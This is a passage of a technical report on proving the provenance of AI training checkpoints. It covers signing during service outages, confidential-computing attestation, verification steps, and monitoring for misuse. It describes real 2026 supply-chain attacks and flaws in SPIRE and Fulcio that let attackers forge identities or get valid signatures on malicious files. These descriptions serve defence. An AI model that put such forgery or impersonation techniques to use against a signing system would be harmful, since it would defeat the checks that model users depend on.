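According to SPIFFE, SPIRE's agent checks in with its server every five seconds. After each failed check, it multiplies the wait by 1.5 and varies it randomly by 10%, up to a limit of four minutes, which it reaches after about nine and a half minutes. The agent may therefore take another four minutes to notice that the server is back, and a replacement pod that needs a new registration entry has to wait until it does. Administrators can lower the limit, for example to 30 seconds, with a setting that is still experimental.

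How long signing can continue during an outage depends on which service is down:

| Unreachable service | What still works | What the job has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API server | The current signing token, for 2 to 10 minutes | Wait for a new token |
| SPIRE server | X.509-SVIDs, for 30 to 60 minutes at the default lifetime | Wait before requesting a JWT-SVID |
| Fulcio | Requests for new tokens | Request a fresh token for the next attempt |
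| Rekor | The current certificate, for up to 10 minutes | Start again with a new token and key if the outage lasts longer |

SPIRE's `availability_target` setting applies only to X.509-SVIDs, so it doesn't help a job that signs with JWT-SVIDs. An agent can cache a JWT-SVID, but at the default lifetime of five minutes, the one from the last checkpoint will have expired long before the next. If an agent keeps its private key only in memory and restarts during a server outage, it has to repeat node attestation. It can't do that without the server, so no workload on that machine can get an SVID.

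A signer must also not treat a partly completed signing as a success. If an upload to Rekor fails, Tekton Chains still stores the provenance statement, but without the log's proof, and people who verify offline get no warning that the proof is missing. Unless the signature has another timestamp, a training job should treat the affected checkpoint as unsigned and repeat the whole signing exchange.

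After a six-hour outage, three checkpoints are unsigned. Signing the newest manifest covers all three, because the manifests are chained and the newest contains the digests of the other two. No later checkpoint will cover the final model, so worker 0 should stay running until it has signed that model. The other 63 pods can exit and release their GPUs.

If a machine fails during a Fulcio outage, the job has to resume while its newest checkpoints are unsigned. Going back to the last signed checkpoint could waste six hours of training, or 3,072 GPU-hours. Loading an unsigned one would give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. A signing service can reduce the lost training by recording each hash in its own database when it arrives and signing it once Fulcio is back. The job can compare the checkpoint files with that record before loading them.

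## Having hardware measure the specification

Administrators can defeat every arrangement described so far, because they control the machines that run the digest service, the signing service and the admission rules. A company may accept this risk for its own records, but it may be unacceptable to a customer, a regulator, or a company that rents its cluster from a provider it doesn't fully trust. Recent server processors can sign a statement about the software a machine started with, using a key the administrators don't have.

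### From the processor's key to the container

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Older designs protect a single process, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine (VM), which lets existing programs run with few changes. The processor encrypts the memory of a confidential VM like this with keys that are never shared with the host, the software that starts and manages the VMs.

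On an AMD machine, the chain from the processor to the container has five links:

1. AMD builds a secret into each processor, from which the processor derives its signing key. AMD's certificates let anyone check the signatures.
2. The host loads the VM's initial memory. As Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains, a security unit in the processor adds each page to a running digest: LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ page metadata). The final value, the launch measurement, covers the kernel, its command line and the initial file system.
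3. The host also supplies a short value called host data, which the processor stores without interpreting it.
4. The VM boots, and its software fetches and starts the container.
5. A program in the VM requests a hardware attestation report and adds up to 64 bytes of its own, called report data. The processor signs all these values together with its firmware version.

| Field in the report | Who wrote it | Could an administrator have chosen it? |
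|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The processor | Only by loading different software, which changes the value |
| Host data | Whoever started the VM | Yes, any value |
| Report data | A program inside the VM | Only by controlling that program |
| Firmware version | The processor | Only by running that version |

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) points out that the hardware's guarantee about the software stops at boot time. The processor doesn't measure the container, so the software it did measure has to check it. A verifier therefore needs to know which launch measurement belongs to software that does this check properly. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how reproducible builds of TEE software are, notes that auditing the source code and compiling it to obtain this measurement takes time and more expertise than most end users have.

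### Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space runs one container in a confidential VM with a hardened operating system. A launcher in the VM starts the container and obtains an OIDC token from Google's verification service. If worker 0 of the example ran there, its token would contain these claims, among others:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://confidentialcomputing.googleapis.com",
  "sub": "https://www.googleapis.com/compute/v1/projects/...",
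  "aud": "sigstore",
  "hwmodel": "GCP_INTEL_TDX",
  "swname": "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE",
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "submods": {
    "confidential_space": {"support_attributes": ["LATEST", "STABLE", "USABLE"]},
    "container": {
      "image_digest": "sha256:a41c...",
      "args": ["python", "/app/train.py", "--config=/app/base.yaml",
               "--data-manifest=sha256:7d1e...", "--lr=0.0003"],
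      "env_override": {},
      "restart_policy": "Never"
    },
    "nvidia_gpu": {"cc_mode": "ON", "cc_feature": "SPT"}
  }
}
```

According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the `args` claim holds the full command line, including the program's path. The `env` claim lists the environment variables explicitly passed to the container, with their values. A verifier can therefore read the settings directly, without a digest service or a canonical form. Anyone else who receives the token can read them too, so passwords don't belong in those variables.

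Like the specification digest, the token covers files that the container loads later only if the job pins them, so the configuration file is in the image here. The token also describes a single VM and doesn't include the number of workers.

Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives sample rules for verifiers, such as `size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0`, which checks that the operator replaced none of the image's environment variables. Verifiers can easily leave out a necessary rule. The security firm NCC Group (2025) warned that an access rule on Amazon's cloud that doesn't require `STABLE` among the support attributes may accept a container running on a debug image, which lacks the normal protections. Google's token for an ordinary confidential VM is weaker still for this purpose, since Google Cloud's sample token identifies the machine but contains nothing about a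 container.

The example run couldn't use Confidential Space as of May 2026, because the service supported only NVIDIA's H100, with one GPU per VM, and each pod in the example has eight GPUs. The `cc_mode` claim also covers only the GPU's driver, not the entire device.

Google, rather than the processor, signs the token. Google also operates the hosts, so Confidential Space suits a verifier who distrusts the company's administrators but trusts Google.

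### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that keeps Kubernetes but starts each pod in its own confidential VM. The control plane and the kubelet can still ask an agent in the VM to start containers, but the agent follows a policy that they can't change. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, uses this design as follows:

1. A tool reads the pod description and generates a policy for what may run. The policy goes into a document called initdata, which the user attaches to the pod as an annotation.
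2. The node starts a VM and puts the hash of the initdata into the host data field. Intel's equivalent field is MRCONFIGID.
3. Before the agent starts, a program in the VM checks the initdata against this hash.
4. The agent loads the policy and applies it to each request from the node.

An administrator can put any hash into the field, but the check inside the VM fails if the hash doesn't match the initdata. If the administrator changes both the hash and the initdata, the report contains a hash that isn't on the verifier's list. To check a pod description, the verifier generates the policy from it with the same tool and settings, hashes the resulting initdata and compares that hash with the one in the report.

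The hardware field is 32 bytes long on AMD and 48 on Intel. Initdata checks failed partly because instructions mixed SHA-256 and SHA-384, according to a Red Hat bug report.

The policy covers a pod rather than the whole Job, so its hash can't replace the specification digest. The policy also has to allow some variation. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM describe a tool that rejects requests by default but accepts environment variables that Kubernetes generates for its services. A training policy would also have to let each worker's index vary. If a webhook adds a sidecar after the tool generates the policy, the agent should refuse to start the sidecar. The tool therefore needs the pod description as the cluster will run it.

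Measuring a policy's hash is useful only if the policy itself is sound. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns that the default policy is permissive and unsuitable for production. At a minimum, the user must disable `ExecProcessRequest`, which would let an administrator run commands inside the pod. A strict policy that does this blocks the shell access that an admission rule had to block earlier, and an administrator can't restore it.

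| Part of the job specification | Confidential Space | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Digest in the token | Covered if the pod description pins the digest |
| Command and arguments | Full text in the token | Covered by a strict policy |
| Environment | Variables passed to the container, and overrides | Covered, except what the policy lets vary |
| Configuration files | Only if they are in the image or the program checks a pinned hash | The same, plus any files in the initdata |
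| Datasets and starting weights | Only through a pinned manifest that the program checks | The same |
| Number of workers | Not covered | Not covered |

### From a report to a certificate

A job can request an identity with a hardware attestation report instead of a service-account token. A program in the VM generates a key pair and requests a report with the digest of its public key in the report data. It sends the report and the public key to an issuer, which checks the processor's signature, the firmware version, the launch measurement and the host data, then issues a certificate for that key. The certificate can contain a SPIFFE ID such as `spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/spec/9c1f...` if the issuer has a list that maps initdata hashes to specifications. Contrast already works much like this. Its Coordinator component issues certificates to pods whose initdata is on its list.

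Fulcio accepts tokens rather than hardware reports, so a service that checks the reports has to act as an OIDC issuer. Confidential Space already provides such a service, and a private Fulcio instance could accept its tokens. But Google nests the container's claims two levels deep, while the Fulcio templates in the earlier example use only top-level claims. An administrator should test whether the templates can read the nested values.

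If administrators run the issuer on an ordinary machine, they can issue the same certificate without any hardware report. The issuer therefore has to run in a TEE as well, or the job has to store the report next to the signature for the verifier to check. Storing the report requires less trust, but every verifier must then be able to parse AMD's or Intel's report format.

Standards for such identities are at an early stage. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, has a group on "trustworthy workload identity", and the IETF, the internet standards body, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025) presents the Consortium's analysis of gaps in the WIMSE work. The next version of the draft, on the IETF site, limits "workload" to the software and configuration that remote verification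 covers. By that definition, a script that `run-17` loads from an unpinned shared disk isn't part of the workload.

The group's chair works at JPMorgan Chase, and his slides, IETF's *Trustworthy Workload Identity Extensions for WIMSE*, explain the bank's interest. The bank runs thousands of applications in over a hundred jurisdictions, and the slides give a hypothetical example of a country that requires it to run unexplained software on its proxy servers as a condition of doing business. A November 2025 draft (IETF, 2025) presented the same definitions to a second working group, RATS, which specializes in hardware evidence. A July 2026 draft (IETF, 2026) still builds on them and adds a role called a broker. A company that wants attested identities this year will have to use a product such as Contrast or write its own issuer.

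### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues use a TEE to show that a program came from particular source code, without anyone having to repeat the build. Training has the same difficulty that they had to solve, because a build runs arbitrary code in the same VM as the software that records it. The processor protects the VM from the host, but it doesn't protect one program in the VM from another. Their design therefore adds a sandbox:

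1. The host starts a fresh VM from a public image. A small program called the Enclave Client starts first and opens a sandbox.
2. A build runner in the sandbox downloads the repository and reports its commit hash. The Enclave Client accepts this hash only once, before any code from the repository runs.
3. The build runs in the sandbox and reports the digest of its output.
4. The Enclave Client requests a hardware attestation report that covers the image, the commit hash and the output digest. The system publishes the report in a public log and destroys the VM.

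The prototype uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's own cards sign the report. Hugenroth and colleagues built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to build reproducibly. The builds took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary host and 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE, about 14% longer. With gVisor, a stricter sandbox, they took 2 hours 14 minutes. Starting each VM added 42 seconds on average.

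For a 21-day run, 42 seconds is negligible, even if the job restarts several times. The other timings are a poor guide to training, because compilers depend on the CPU and disk while training spends most of its time on GPUs. Nitro Enclaves also have no direct access to other hardware, so a version for GPU training would need a different kind of TEE.

The design carries over well. A small recorder in each VM could hash the specification before the training program starts, keep the signing key outside the sandbox, and accept checkpoint hashes from inside. The recorder is essentially the signing service, moved to where neither researchers nor administrators can alter it. As before, the training program would supply the checkpoint hashes, and it would also have to verify each checkpoint it resumes from.

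*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that puts the digest of a SLSA provenance statement into the report data. The hardware report then serves as the signature on the statement, so the system needs neither Fulcio nor a separate signing key. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's VM image from public source to obtain the expected launch measurement. But an inner sandbox is still a longer-term goal. Without one, a malicious build script might interfere with the program that writes the statement, which is a serious gap for a company worried about its own researchers.

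A company may also refuse to publish its training code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adapts attestable builds to private software. The builder publishes digests of the source code and build configuration, along with a measurement of the resulting program, and the hardware report covers these values. The verifier never receives the code or the program. An auditor with access to the source could vouch for its digest, and outsiders could then check that the program running in the TEE matches the published measurement.

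### What confidential training costs

Encryption adds little time to the GPUs' calculations, but it slows the traffic between them. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid trained models on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, with the protections on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, which also develops Kettle, so they have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead.

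| Model and number format | Step without protection | Step with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41-billion-parameter dense model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

The 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even without protection. This suggests that its set-up was not well tuned, so the 24% figure deserves less weight.

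Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported far larger overheads for data-parallel training, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients (the computed corrections to the weights) after each batch. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. With n GPUs and k exchanges per step, the system performs 4k(n − 1) encryption and decryption operations. GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per step, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger groups cut its slowdown to 3.03 times.

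NVIDIA had not released a suitable multi-GPU driver, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own GPU programs. They also trained GPT-2 XL with a single example per GPU, which left little computation to overlap with the traffic. For eight GPUs in one machine, Asad and Grunseid's 10 to 13% slowdown is the better estimate because they measured NVIDIA's actual encryption. A 21-day run would then take two to three days longer.

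Neither paper measured training across several machines, where the overhead could be much higher. In confidential mode, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the CPU on both machines. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU on the encrypted path between CPU and GPU.

Suppose each of the 64 machines holds a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model, split across its eight GPUs. Each GPU would send and receive about 20 gigabytes of gradients per step. If one processor core handles both directions, the transfer adds about four seconds to a 15.8-second step, unless the program can overlap it with computation. The same paper gives a speed of only 3.5 gigabytes per second for data going to the GPU, and at that speed the delay would be nearly 12 seconds. A company should measure a few machines before committing 512 GPUs to this. A coming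 standard, TDISP, should let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used don't support it yet.

### What the verifier still has to trust

Each report covers one machine. If a verifier checks only worker 0, an administrator could run the other 63 workers on ordinary machines with altered code. Their false gradients would change the weights, and worker 0's signature on the result would still be valid. Collecting a report from every machine would work, but the list grows each time the controller replaces a pod. A simpler approach is to have the pinned training program accept connections only from workers whose certificates were issued based on reports for the same specification. Worker 0's report then covers the program that enforces this rule. The workers also have to encrypt their network traffic, because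 the processor and GPU protect data only within a machine.

Physical access is a bigger problem when a company owns its data centre. Arko and Asad exclude attacks with probes on the memory bus, induced hardware faults or opened chips. That is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud provider, because the provider's staff would need to reach the right machine with special equipment. But if the verifier distrusts a company that owns its machines, the hardware report is much weaker evidence, because that company has physical access to them. Renting the machines from an independent provider would help.

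Side channels are indirect leaks, for example through the timing of memory accesses. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that many of them don't matter for provenance, which requires correct execution but not secrecy. This holds if the processor signs the output digest directly. If a program in the VM signs with its own key, an attacker who extracts that key through a side channel can sign other files.

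The verifier has to trust AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA too for the GPUs. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating a reproducible build on processors from different makers, so that the result is sound if at least one maker is honest. This doesn't work for training, which rarely produces identical weights twice. For firmware flaws, they suggest rejecting the affected outputs and rebuilding them on patched machines. The attestation report contains the firmware version, so a verifier can tell which checkpoints came from vulnerable machines, but rebuilding them would mean repeating the training.

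## Verifying the signature and recognising failures

A recipient of a checkpoint from `run-17` has the model files and the bundle that worker 0 saved next to them. The signature is useful only if the recipient checks it, and people often skip that check with ordinary software. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) simulated a compromised package repository that injected malicious code into the downloads of 25 popular package managers. Fewer than half used lockfiles (lists of expected versions and hashes) that detected the tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. A training platform should therefore run the check automatically and refuse to load a model that fails it.

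### The checks in order

The example run used SPIRE and a private Fulcio, so its certificate has the specification digest in field 19 and the Job's UID in field 21. The verifier should proceed as follows:

1. Hash every model file and compare the hashes with the signed manifest.
2. Check the signature with the certificate's public key, and check that the certificate leads back to the company's Fulcio root. The root must come from a separate source, because anyone who can replace the model can also replace a root file stored beside it.
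3. Check the log's proof and its signed time, or a timestamp authority's. The time must fall within the certificate's ten minutes.
4. Compare the OIDC issuer and the SAN with the expected values, character by character.
5. Read the specification digest and compare it with a list of approved specifications.
6. Check that whoever stated the digest was entitled to state it.

Nobody should load the model before all six checks pass, because some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code while they load.

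With the syntax that Sigstore published for its model-signing tool, the command for the last checkpoint is:

```
model_signing verify ckpt-252 \
  --signature ckpt-252.sig \
  --identity https://train.example/pretrain/trainer \
  --identity_provider https://spire.example
```

For a private Sigstore instance, the verifier must also give the tool the company's trust file. The command covers steps 1 to 4, but it has no option for a specification digest, so it would accept a checkpoint from any Job that ran as "trainer". It also doesn't check whether the Job exists in the company's records, or whether somebody else signed a different file for the same training step.

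For step 5, a person can print the certificate from the bundle:

```
jq -r .verificationMaterial.certificate.rawBytes ckpt-252.sig \
  | base64 -d | openssl x509 -inform DER -noout -text
```

This only displays the fields and verifies nothing, so it should follow a successful run of the first command on the same file. An automated verifier would do both in one program and apply a rule like this one:

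```json
{
  "issuer": "https://spire.example",
  "san": "https://train.example/pretrain/trainer",
  "spec_digests": ["sha256:9c1f..."],
  "job_uids": ["4d7a..."]
}
```

Without the last line, any run of the approved specification would pass. The rule belongs somewhere that the researchers can't edit.

Step 6 is necessary because a researcher can type `9c1f...` into a provenance statement and sign it as "trainer". The verifier should accept a digest only from field 19 of a certificate that the company's Fulcio issued for a SPIRE token, or from a provenance statement from the platform's signing service.

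An exact match in step 4 can still accept the wrong signer if a name changes hands. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how this happened at npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Maintainers tell npm which GitHub repository may publish a package. GitHub's tokens contain the repository's permanent number, but npm compared only the name. When a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, anyone could register the old name and publish the package with a valid provenance statement. According to npm's documentation, the first successful publication now ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. The same thing could happen on the training cluster if somebody deleted the namespace "pretrain" and another team later reused the name. The Job's UID protects against this because Kubernetes doesn't reuse UIDs.

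Users outside the company may not have the list of approved specifications. For them, SLSA describes a signed verification summary, in which a trusted verifier performs all the checks and publishes one result. Outside users then check a single signature, but have to trust the verifier's judgement.

### Seven cases from the example run

The table compares five arrangements. In the "Pod UID" column, the verifier can look up the specification each pod was created with. The "Digest" column uses the SPIRE route, in which admission control pins images and protects owner references. In the hardware column, each confidential VM has a strict policy inside it and a certificate for a key that stays in the VM.

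| Case | Namespace and account | Pod UID | Digest | Signing service | Hardware measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest job | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Different image under the same service account | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Same image with other arguments | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Altered job with a label copied from `run-17` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
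| Re-pushed tag | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Token taken from the pod and used elsewhere | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught | Caught |
| Image changed after admission | Missed | Missed | Missed without an extra rule | Caught if it compares the pod with the template | Prevented |

A copied label has no effect here because the platform finds the Job through the pod's UID and owner reference.

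Attackers commonly re-push tags. In March 2026, they overwrote 76 of the 77 version tags of a GitHub component that runs the security scanner Trivy, according to GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026). Pipelines that referred to the component by tag then ran code that stole their credentials. In the training example, a record of the pod's specification would contain only `train:v3` both before and after a re-push, whereas the digest route replaces the tag with the digest at admission.

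A signing service would accept a stolen token too, since its claims are accurate, but it can refuse a duplicate checkpoint or a request from an address that doesn't belong to the pod. Hardware helps only if the certificate is bound to a key inside the VM, because a thief can use an OIDC token from Google's Confidential Space like any other stolen token.

Malware that looks for such tokens already exists. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports on two malicious releases of a Microsoft package in November 2026. Their code ran every time Python started, even if no program used the package. It read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes and requested new identity tokens from cloud services. StepSecurity, one of the firms that analysed it, found no confirmation that any service issued one. Changing stored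 passwords wouldn't cancel tokens that a service had issued. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends blocking outbound connections that aren't on an approved list. This suits training pods, which need to reach only a few services, but it doesn't stop malware from signing a file inside the pod.

If someone changes the image of a running pod, Kubernetes restarts the container with the new image, but the pod's UID, its owner and the Job's digest stay the same. The extra rule in the table rejects such edits at admission.

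If the approved image contains malware, every arrangement in the table still accepts the result, because the specification is the expected one and the platform ran it faithfully.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Several attacks on software packages in 2026 produced correct signatures on malicious files. These attacks are the closest available evidence of how model provenance might fail, because package builds and training jobs both take a short-lived token from the platform and exchange it at Fulcio.

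The attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, took place on 11 May. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) gives the timeline from the project's own report: the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. SLSA explains the three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the repository. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such proposals with the permissions of the main repository.
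2. That code placed altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files. They read the job's OIDC token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The signed records accurately named the workflow that ran the malicious code, so a verifier with a list of expected values would have accepted the packages. The records contained nothing about the cache.

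According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, several security firms considered this the first npm attack with valid SLSA level 3 provenance. SLSA disagrees because, although the signatures were valid, npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and the attack depended on a shared cache and an accessible token, both of which level 3 forbids. SLSA has the better argument, since the level describes how the platform isolates its jobs, which a valid signature does not show. A verifier therefore has to learn the level from an assessment of the platform.

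The problem did show in the workflow run status, which is recorded outside the provenance. Both runs that published packages ended in "failure" because the malware broke the project's tests. TanStack wasn't monitoring for publications from failed runs and learned of the attack from outside researchers, who noticed it within about 20 minutes.

In two later attacks, the attacker used a stolen account to change the source code. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes an attack on at least 32 Red Hat packages in June. The attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push orphan commits, which belong to no reviewed branch, and then started the normal workflows on them. The packages had valid provenance, but a verifier who required the commit to be in the main branch's history could have rejected them. That check would not have stopped an attack in August, when an attacker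 took over the account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. According to the SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, this attacker pushed malicious code directly to the main branch before publishing a release.

SLSA suggests also requiring signed evidence of how each commit was reviewed. For training jobs, the equivalent is evidence that a second person approved the job specification. Otherwise an attacker with one researcher's account could add a malicious specification to the approved list, and all six checks would pass.

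The October attack on LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to AI models, is more encouraging for verifiers because the signed record did contain a wrong value. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker had GitHub tokens from three engineers. The attacker used one account to change and start the release workflow, another to approve the release, and the third to delete the workflow's records. The changed workflow took its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, and the build record for the container image named the false repository.

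LiteLLM had tightened its release process after an attack in March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, short-lived publishing credentials and an account tied to one office laptop among the measures, although the team had temporarily widened its release permissions that week. LiteLLM had expected signing to protect users if attackers stole registry passwords, altered published files or moved tags, and it does, provided users check the signature. In October, however, the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). That version would have passed a check for LiteLLM's signature and failed only a comparison of its source repository with the expected name.

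The deleted workflow records made the investigation harder, but the image's build record still showed the false repository. A training platform can have the same safeguard if the signed provenance statement and a copy of the job records are kept where the people who submit jobs can't delete them.

### Flaws in SPIRE and Fulcio

The identity systems worked as designed in the package attacks, but in 2026 the SPIRE and Fulcio projects fixed flaws that could have caused their software to issue credentials to the wrong party.

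SPIRE's `aws_iid` plugin checks the signed document that an AWS virtual machine uses to identify itself. According to SPIRE's release notes, as copied by NewReleases, the plugin verified the signature on one copy of the document but read the machine's identity from a separate field. The sender could write anything in that field, so an attacker who controlled any AWS virtual machine could impersonate any other. SPIRE fixed this in version 1.14.6, and NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.13.6* lists the same fix for the older series.

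The same release fixed a flaw in join tokens, which are supposed to work only once. If two machines presented the same token at the same moment, both could succeed, because the server didn't check whether its attempt to delete the token had removed anything.

The `azure_imds` plugin, which does the same job for Microsoft's cloud, had a similar flaw in its certificate checks. Azure's signed document comes with a set of certificates. The plugin checked that the first certificate came from Azure, but verified the signature with another that the sender could choose. As NewReleases records, an attacker could include a genuine Azure certificate, sign a forged document with an unrelated one and impersonate any virtual machine. The flaw is fixed in version 1.15.1 and, for the previous series, in version 1.14.7 (NewReleases, *github spiffe/spire v1.14.7*). Versions before 1.14.0 don't include the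 plugin.

NVD's *CVE-2026-46354* (2026) describes a related error in which Coder's software for remote development environments checked the Azure certificate but never verified the signature. **A program that checks a signed document must take the identity from exactly the bytes that the signature covers.** A model verifier breaks this rule if it checks one bundle and then reads the specification digest from another file.

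If the company rented its GPU machines from AWS and ran an unpatched SPIRE server, an attacker who impersonated one of those machines could receive the SVIDs meant for its pods. The pod UIDs would be real, so the CredentialComposer plugin would add the correct digest, and the resulting signature would pass all six checks. After upgrading, administrators should compare SPIRE's records of attested nodes with the cloud provider's records for the period before the fix, because the signatures contain no trace of the impersonation.

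Fulcio's flaw, CVE-2026-49478, affects all versions before 1.8.6. It concerns how Fulcio fetches an issuer's public keys. Fulcio first downloads a small configuration page from the issuer's address, and this page gives the location of the keys. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49478* (2026), dated 30 June, lists three problems:

- If the issuer's server redirected the request to another host, Fulcio followed. A compromised issuer could make Fulcio send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach.
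- The redirect could lead to a page that named the attacker's own keys. Fulcio stored these keys and would then accept tokens that the attacker had signed.
- Fulcio uses a service-account token to fetch keys from its own cluster's API server. In some configurations it also sent this token to outside hosts.

The second problem is the most serious for provenance because an attacker could write any claims into such a token, including an approved specification digest, and Fulcio would put them into a certificate.

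According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49478*, the new version rejects redirects to a different host and sends the service-account token only to the local API server. There is no workaround, so administrators of a private Fulcio have to upgrade. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 but the attack as complex, since the attacker must first control an issuer that Fulcio trusts or that issuer's redirects.

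Part of the problem involved wildcard issuers, which are configuration entries that each cover many addresses, such as all of a cloud provider's clusters. CIRCL's *Fulcio vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via MetaIssuer Regex Bypass* (2026) lists an earlier flaw that let attackers bypass the pattern for these entries. A company with a single SPIRE server can avoid wildcards by entering the server's exact address.

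### How misuse appears in practice

An overly broad verification rule causes no errors, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, accepts a regular expression in place of an exact identity. Suppose an administrator writes this:

```
--certificate-identity-regexp 'https://train.example/pretrain'
```

The pattern has no end marker, so it also matches `https://train.example/pretrain-test/trainer`, a namespace where interns might run experiments. A dot in a regular expression matches any character, so the pattern would also match `https://train-example/pretrain`, and the LiteLLM attack makes such one-character differences a practical concern.

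An administrator can find overly broad rules by extracting every SAN from the company's log and listing which ones each rule accepts. The team can also keep a few signatures that must fail, such as those from a test job with a different image, and run the verifier on them after every rule change. If one of them passes, the rule that accepted it is too broad.

Misuse of the identity itself is more likely to appear in the logs. A monitor should compare each new entry with the platform's job records:

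- The Job's UID in the certificate exists in the records, with the same specification digest.
- The Job was running at the time of the signature. A JWT-SVID lasts five minutes by default and a Fulcio certificate ten, so a signature more than 15 minutes after the Job ended can't come from a token that SPIRE issued during the run.
- The signed manifest is part of the chain of checkpoints, and no other manifest has the same training step.

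Kubernetes can delete finished Jobs automatically, so the platform has to copy their UIDs, digests, and start and end times to a separate store first. Otherwise, every old signature will eventually look as if it never had a matching job.

Most discrepancies will probably have an innocent cause, and the investigation should start with the likely ones:

| What the monitor finds | Innocent explanation | Possible misuse |
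|---|---|---|
| Two signatures for one training step | A retry after a failed upload, a resumed run, or two pods with index 0 | Somebody signed altered weights from inside a real pod |
| A signature with no matching Job | Incomplete job records | A forged token, or a flaw in SPIRE or Fulcio |
| An unknown digest under "trainer" | A new experiment | A job with altered code |
| A certificate in the CT log but no signature in Rekor | Rekor was unavailable | Somebody signed a file and kept the signature out of the log |
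| A signature from a Job that later failed | A machine broke down after the checkpoint | Malicious code disrupted the job, as at TanStack |

Two signatures over identical files almost certainly come from a retry. If the files differ, the company should find out which checkpoint the run continued from.

The CT log is worth monitoring as well as Rekor, because a thief can obtain a certificate, sign a file and use a timestamp authority instead of Rekor. A verifier that accepts timestamps from either source would accept that signature. If the verifier required a Rekor entry for every model, the thief would have to leave a record there that a monitor could find.

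When the company confirms a misuse, it has no certificate to revoke because the certificate expired within ten minutes, but the signature remains valid. The company has to publish the digests of the affected files and have verifiers reject those digests. Users who verified the model earlier won't learn of the problem unless they check again, so a system that loads models should repeat the check each time it starts, using a current list of rejected digests.
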